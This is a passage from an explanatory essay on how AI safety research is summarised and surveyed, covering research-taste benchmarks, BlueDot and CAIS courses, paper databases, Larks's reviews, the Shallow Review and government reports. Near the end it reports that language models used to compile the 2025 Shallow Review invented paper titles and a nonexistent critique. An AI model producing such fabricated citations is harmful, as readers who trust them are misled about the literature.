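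*TASTE* is an imperfect guide to digests because it deals with proposals, which have no results yet, while a digest editor chooses among finished papers. Baig and colleagues also did not test whether models can summarise a paper accurately, and a model might do that very well but still be poor at choosing which paper to summarise. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that either side had been given enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

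Two other tests come nearer to an editor's task. In *TastyBench*, researchers showed models summaries of papers in pairs and asked which would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but they date from late 2025, and the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, then compared these with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature as those researchers, and 18% at arriving at the same ideas. Citing what a field will cite is not quite the same as picking what it should read, but it depends on a similar sense of which work matters.

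Models do much better when a benchmark can score their choices. MINT Research describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. For comparison, 28 safety researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents could see from the scores whether a method had worked, but a digest editor gets almost no such feedback, as Shah found when he tried to work out what readers did with his newsletter.

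## Who maintains the courses, databases and reviews that give the whole picture?

A digest tells a working researcher what came out recently. A newcomer choosing a speciality, or a funder choosing between organisations, needs a course, database or review that sets out what the field contains. Somebody has to keep revising these overviews for them to stay useful. A 2019 issue of Shah's newsletter is still a fair account of what people were publishing that week, but an overview from 2019 would send a newcomer to groups that have closed and projects that researchers have dropped, and the newcomer would have no way of telling.

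### Courses

The best-known course grew out of a curriculum by Richard Ngo, the first volunteer on Shah's newsletter. Ngo was working on governance at OpenAI when the organisers invited applicants in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Participants discussed the readings with a knowledgeable facilitator, then did their own project.

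BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022, now runs the successors to that course. By March 2026 it had merged the AI Safety Fundamentals websites into its own platform, according to its page for *Frontier AI Governance*. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes (2026) lists four courses: Frontier AI Governance, AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and Biosecurity. *AGI Strategy* is free and helps people decide which kind of work suits them. The technical course covers approaches to training safer models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and ways to limit harm. A software engineer who took it wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the interpretability unit had changed what they were working on.

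BlueDot has raised $35 million, far more than anyone has spent on the other unofficial overviews described here. Even so, its public figures for people trained since 2022 differ, with over 5,000 in one place and over 10,000 on the page for *Technical AI Safety*, presumably because it updated only one of them.

In *Course portfolio vision*, BlueDot described a plan to hire specialists who would look for gaps in the field, recruit people who could fill them, design courses with outside experts and place the graduates in jobs. This gives paid staff a reason to keep the readings current. It also ties the readings to the jobs that BlueDot thinks need filling, so the courses may leave out papers that matter a great deal to researchers.

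Anyone can reuse BlueDot's curricula without asking, so local groups don't have to write their own, though some do. MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still uses the old name. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week version offered over the summer, with no work outside the weekly meetings.

Dan Hendrycks spent eight months preparing CAIS's course, Introduction to ML Safety. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* (2022), his team called Ngo's course the best conceptual overview available, but they wanted a course about experiments on machine learning systems, with university-style lectures and assignments. They also thought most existing material assumed readers were already open to the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which many machine learning researchers are not.

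The course has seven sections, including robustness, monitoring and alignment, and leaves out research areas without an experimental side. CAIS described it as a beta version and promised improvements over the following year. Two lectures were still missing, one because there was so little experimental work on stopping AI systems from seeking power. When a reader suggested a paper on systems that learn the wrong goal, the team added it at once.

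A course written in the summer of 2022 predates ChatGPT, so a student who took the original version would miss most of the research on the models people now use. Hendrycks has since written a textbook for a broader audience, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024).

Hendrycks's team argued that newcomers struggle to learn a field from a bare list of posts and papers. A good course gives them a few readings in a sensible order, and often someone to answer their questions. This replaces much of what Shah's newsletter offered them, and probably improves on it, since he was writing for people who already knew the basics.

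A course can't replace Shah's opinions on new papers. Course designers have little reason to add a paper until people agree that it is important. Shah often wrote soon after publication, before people had agreed, when a researcher most needs to hear that a result is weaker than it looks. Students also never find out which papers the designer rejected, or why.

### Databases

Shah's spreadsheet was the closest thing the field had to a reference work that included opinions. He was still maintaining it in August 2021. He generated the newsletter from it, so its summaries presumably end with issue 173, in July 2022. Nobody seems to have taken over the spreadsheet.

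A larger database, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), had used the spreadsheet as one of its sources. It collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare organisations and to give other people a database to build on. They aimed to include nearly all formal research since 2016 from 17 organisations that worked on safety, which came to about 360 items. About 570 other items were older, less formal or from elsewhere.

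Riedel and Deibel's own analysis shows why a database like this is weakest on recent work. They counted 73 technical papers from the 17 organisations in 2019 but only 50 in 2020, possibly because researchers had not yet told their organisations about their newest papers. They also found papers through review articles, which can't list anything published after them. They were not satisfied with this explanation, because research on governance and forecasting showed no such drop, and they warned readers not to draw strong conclusions. Still, both problems affect the latest year most, which is the period a digest covers best.

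Riedel and Deibel offered no opinions on the papers, but they had to decide which ones to include. In the EA Forum discussion of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that they had included one paper by Hendrycks and left out another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind. Steinhardt worried that this would count against doctoral students in particular.

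Riedel agreed that the database favoured safety organisations, because asking them for lists was the quickest way to find papers. Following citations took too long and needed technical knowledge that neither he nor Deibel had. Riedel couldn't tell that some papers Steinhardt considered important were notable, even after reading their abstracts. Leaving out opinions saved the work of writing them down, but somebody still had to know the field well enough to see what was missing.

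Riedel called the database a personal side project. He and Deibel suggested that a graduate student could maintain and expand it for a year. In May 2021 they released it under a licence that let anyone reuse it.

That August, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute launched AI Safety Papers, a website he had built in a few weeks for searching the database. It showed the Alignment Newsletter's summaries beside the papers. One researcher who tried it thought the summaries were great because Google Scholar rarely leads to commentary on a paper. However, the researcher found little on their current topic.

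The site's data stopped in December 2020, eight months earlier. The site did not update automatically, so Riedel and Deibel had to revise the database before Gooen could import the changes. Gooen expected them to revise it every several months or so. He said he would be busy with other things and invited anyone who wanted to maintain the site to do so. Readers later asked whether the database and the site would ever be updated, but apparently got no answer.

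Language models have since taken over some of this work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that one person built alone using Anthropic's model. One commenter found the database's categories too coarse, and its creator was still looking for a better way to include posts from LessWrong and similar sites. Another project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and identified 2,328 on AI safety.

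The Guardrail is a searchable index as well as a weekly digest. Its creator set it up to collect new arXiv papers every day and have Google's Gemini 3 Flash sort them. The creator admits that the model sorts imperfectly but thinks it catches most of what matters. This solves the problem that AI Safety Papers couldn't, because nobody has to find time to update the index. It doesn't solve Riedel's problem, because users still have to trust a model that may misjudge which papers are notable.

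### Annual reviews

A writer who posts as Larks wrote the field's main annual review for six years, starting with *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks read what each organisation had published that year and compared it with the organisation's budget, much as a securities analyst would. Larks took a large financial reserve as a sign that a donation was less urgent. The review was meant for donors, but one early reader noted that it also worked as an overview of the research.

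The last edition of Larks's reviews covered the year to November 2021. The following August, Larks (2022) announced the end of the series in *Larks's Quick takes*, in case somebody else wanted to take it on. The reviews took a lot of time, and Larks was busy, now had many conflicts of interest, and no longer needed the reviews to stay involved in the community.

Larks also thought that small donors had less use for the advice now that Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund were giving so much. If a donor gave to an organisation that these funders supported, the funders would probably give it less. If the funders had turned an organisation down, a donor who thought it worth supporting was likely to be wrong. And if the funders had never heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help.

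Two readers disagreed. One suggested hiring a research assistant and argued that the large funders could now be the audience. Gooen thought the reviews might be worth more than ever, though he accepted that Larks's time was worth more too. FTX and its fund collapsed that November, which weakened Larks's argument, but the other reasons still applied. In a later comment, Larks called the reviews a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and had never been sure how many people they helped. They got plenty of karma, but so did posts that took much less effort. Shah had faced the same lack of feedback.

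Nobody seems to have revived the comparison of charities. The next regular review was *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), in which Gavin and a co-author instead listed every technical agenda Gavin had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. An agenda here is a line of research that may span several papers and organisations. Gavin complained that most overviews of the field were too old to guide anyone, and that the active lines of research had changed completely in five years. He warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims and that nobody, including him and his co-author, had read all the material in it.

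The series has grown with each edition. Gavin posts on LessWrong as technicalities, and the site's list of his posts dates the second edition to 29 December 2024. The third, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, is a project of the consultancy Arb Research and covers the year to 30 November 2025.

| Edition | Links, roughly | Time per entry | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 | Not stated | None when written |
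| 2024 | 300 | About an hour | Donors through Manifund, topped up by Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | 800 | About two hours | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy |

The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas. At two hours each, the entries took around 140 hours, or what Shah spent on nine issues of his newsletter. This leaves out the time spent collecting the papers, editing an 80-page draft and having outside researchers check it. But even double that would be well under half of what Shah spent in his first year, which may help explain why the team has managed three editions.

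The low cost limits what a reader can learn from an entry. The website version of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has an entry on weak-to-strong generalisation, which means using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The entry explains in a sentence how the research is supposed to help, names some of the people involved, estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on it full-time, and lists papers. That is enough for a reader to find someone to ask, but not to tell which of the papers to believe. A commenter had told the team not to produce the 2024 edition because its length would make people think there had been a lot of progress. The team disagreed, but warned readers not to confuse activity with progress.

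For the 2025 edition, the team collected more than 3,000 links and used language models to extract details, filter out irrelevant items and suggest a category for each. The models missed things systematically, so people went through the filtered links again by hand. When the team asked a model to reorganise the categories to fit the papers, the results weren't very good.

Some errors got through. A commenter from AE Studio, a company listed in the review, reported that its entry gave three papers the right links but invented titles. The entry also listed a critique that did not appear to exist, with a placeholder in place of a web address. The team told another reader that people had written the whole review and that it had disclosed how it used language models. The two claims are compatible, because one of the disclosed uses was extracting details about papers. Ten friends had reviewed the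 draft, and the team had asked 50 specialists to check the parts they knew best, but an invented title is easy to miss when the link works.

The team estimates the field is growing by about 20% a year and expects that a list this detailed will eventually be impractical to make by hand, even with help from models. One of them said they were thinking of updating it continuously instead of once a year. That would keep it current, but the work would be ongoing instead of finishing each year.

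### Reports with governments behind them

The overview with the most official support is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The British government provides its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the writing of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated members to its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. Bengio's team also released two shorter updates in October and November 2025, because a year was too long to wait between editions.

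This arrangement avoids several of the problems that ended other overviews, because the report doesn't rely on one person's spare time and its sponsors would notice if it stopped. But it is written for policymakers, who need to know what the evidence shows about AI's capabilities and risks. An interpretability specialist deciding which of two new methods to try would need to look elsewhere. The team also answers to many governments, which gives it good reason to avoid the kind of personal judgement that Shah put in his opinions.

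*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) is closer to a map of research. It divides the subject into areas such as assessing risks and building trustworthy systems, with subsections on topics like the risk of losing control of AI. It also sorts its priorities by policy area for officials. However, it sets out what researchers ought to work on, so it does not replace a review of what they have done.

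### Directories

Readers still have to find these overviews. In May 2023, an EA Forum user compiled a list of newsletters, courses and other resources, partly because the nearest equivalent didn't let readers comment with suggestions. Its descriptions are now out of date. For example, it describes one newsletter's writer as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

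In *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, Robertson and Elverlin (2025) announced a similar page, *Media channels*, on AISafety.com. They made it for newcomers, people trying to keep up, and organisers who want somewhere to send both groups. Robertson added some of the sources that a reader suggested. The page was current to 11 March 2026 and listed 13 newsletters, along with blogs, books, podcasts and videos.

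Each entry describes a source in a sentence or two, without summarising any research. One describes the ML Safety Newsletter as "bimonthly-ish", which is about right for its recent issues. Another describes AI Safety at the Frontier as selecting papers every month, which may no longer be true.
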